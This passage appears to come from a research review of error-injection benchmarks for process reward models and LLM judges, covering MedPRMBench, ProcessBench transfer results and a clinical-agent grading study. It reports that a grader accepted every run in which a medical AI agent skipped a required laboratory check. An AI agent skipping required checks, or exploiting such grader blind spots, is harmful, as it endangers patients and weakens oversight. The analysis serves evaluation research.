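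This is more checking than most of the injection studies above report, but it has two limits. First, models reported the flaws, and nobody established how many were real. One of the three models reported over 14 times as many contradictions between reasoning and verdict as another did for the same records. Second, the check covers which types of error occur, but not how often. Missing steps made up 24% of the reported flaws and reliance on code that never runs only about 1%, so a test with equal numbers of each would differ greatly from the natural mix.

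### What injection makes possible

Builders who inject errors get exact labels without needing experts to find the errors. The labels also help human reviewers. McAleese and colleagues found that reviewers agreed more about which critique was better when they could refer to a known bug.

Injection also lets researchers change one thing at a time. Xu and Gao could change where the written reasoning ended while leaving the error in place, and the CoT-Pass@k audit could change an answer without changing the steps. With natural errors, a mistake that is harder to detect usually comes with a harder question, a stronger solution writer or a longer chain of reasoning.

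Rare errors are perhaps the strongest reason to use injection. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) tested ways of finding errors in the actions of medical AI agents. The original benchmark's grader caught 91% of injected faults but accepted all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a required laboratory check. A rule-based checker then flagged nine (1.5%) of 587 unmodified runs that the grader had accepted. In those nine, the agent had rightly placed no order, but without looking up the laboratory result needed to justify that decision.

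The injected faults exposed a weakness that also mattered in real runs. At a rate of 1.5%, collecting 38 natural examples would take about 2,500 accepted runs, and someone would still have to find the examples. Dangerous but uncommon medical mistakes are also hard to collect, because a sample of ordinary model output might not contain any.

### Transfer from medical training to ProcessBench

Zheng and colleagues trained PRMs on MedPRMBench's medical chains and tested them on mathematics without further training.

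| PRM's base model | MedPRMBench (injected, medical) | PRMBench (injected, mathematics) | ProcessBench (natural, mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | – | 29.6 | 10.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 86.6 | 64.3 | 55.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.4 | 64.4 | 50.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.2 | 56.1 | 25.2 |

Qwen3-8B's ProcessBench F1 rose from 10.8 to 55.3, even though its training included no labelled mathematics. ProcessBench has no edited steps, so the PRM must have learned something more general than how to spot MedPRMBench's editing traces.

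Some of the gain probably comes from learning to use the scoring format. To reduce this effect, the team adjusted the thresholds so that both versions accepted about 98% of sound steps on PRMBench. The trained model then caught 24.7% of faulty steps and the untrained one about 8%. Training still produced a real improvement, but the untrained model did better on this comparison than in the raw scores.

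The PRM's success does not show that MedPRMBench's errors, including those in its hard subset, are realistic, because training examples can be useful without being realistic. Artificial exercises may teach a model to compare each step with the previous ones, which would also help with natural errors. The PRM also learned from 13,740 correct and corrupted chains of all kinds, none of which came from the 700-chain hard subset, so its success is not evidence that the filters chose realistic cases.

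Realistic injected errors can also fail as training material. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), researchers inserted errors into multiplication problems. For each of 100 mistakes that a model had made itself, they drew 10,000 injected errors, and nearly all of the model's mistakes appeared among them. Training on injected errors still did not teach models to correct themselves.

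The important question about a test with injected errors is whether its scores predict scores on natural errors. Of the three trained PRMs, the Llama model did best on MedPRMBench, where the errors are injected, and by far the worst on ProcessBench, where they are natural, which suggests they may not. But it also did worst on PRMBench, where the errors are injected, so the drop may be due more to the change from medicine to mathematics than to the change from injected to natural errors.

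A better test would use natural errors in medical reasoning. Zheng and colleagues suggest having physicians label a set of mistakes that models made on their own. Scoring the nine frontier judges on that set could show whether the hard subset or the full test set better predicts which judges find such mistakes.
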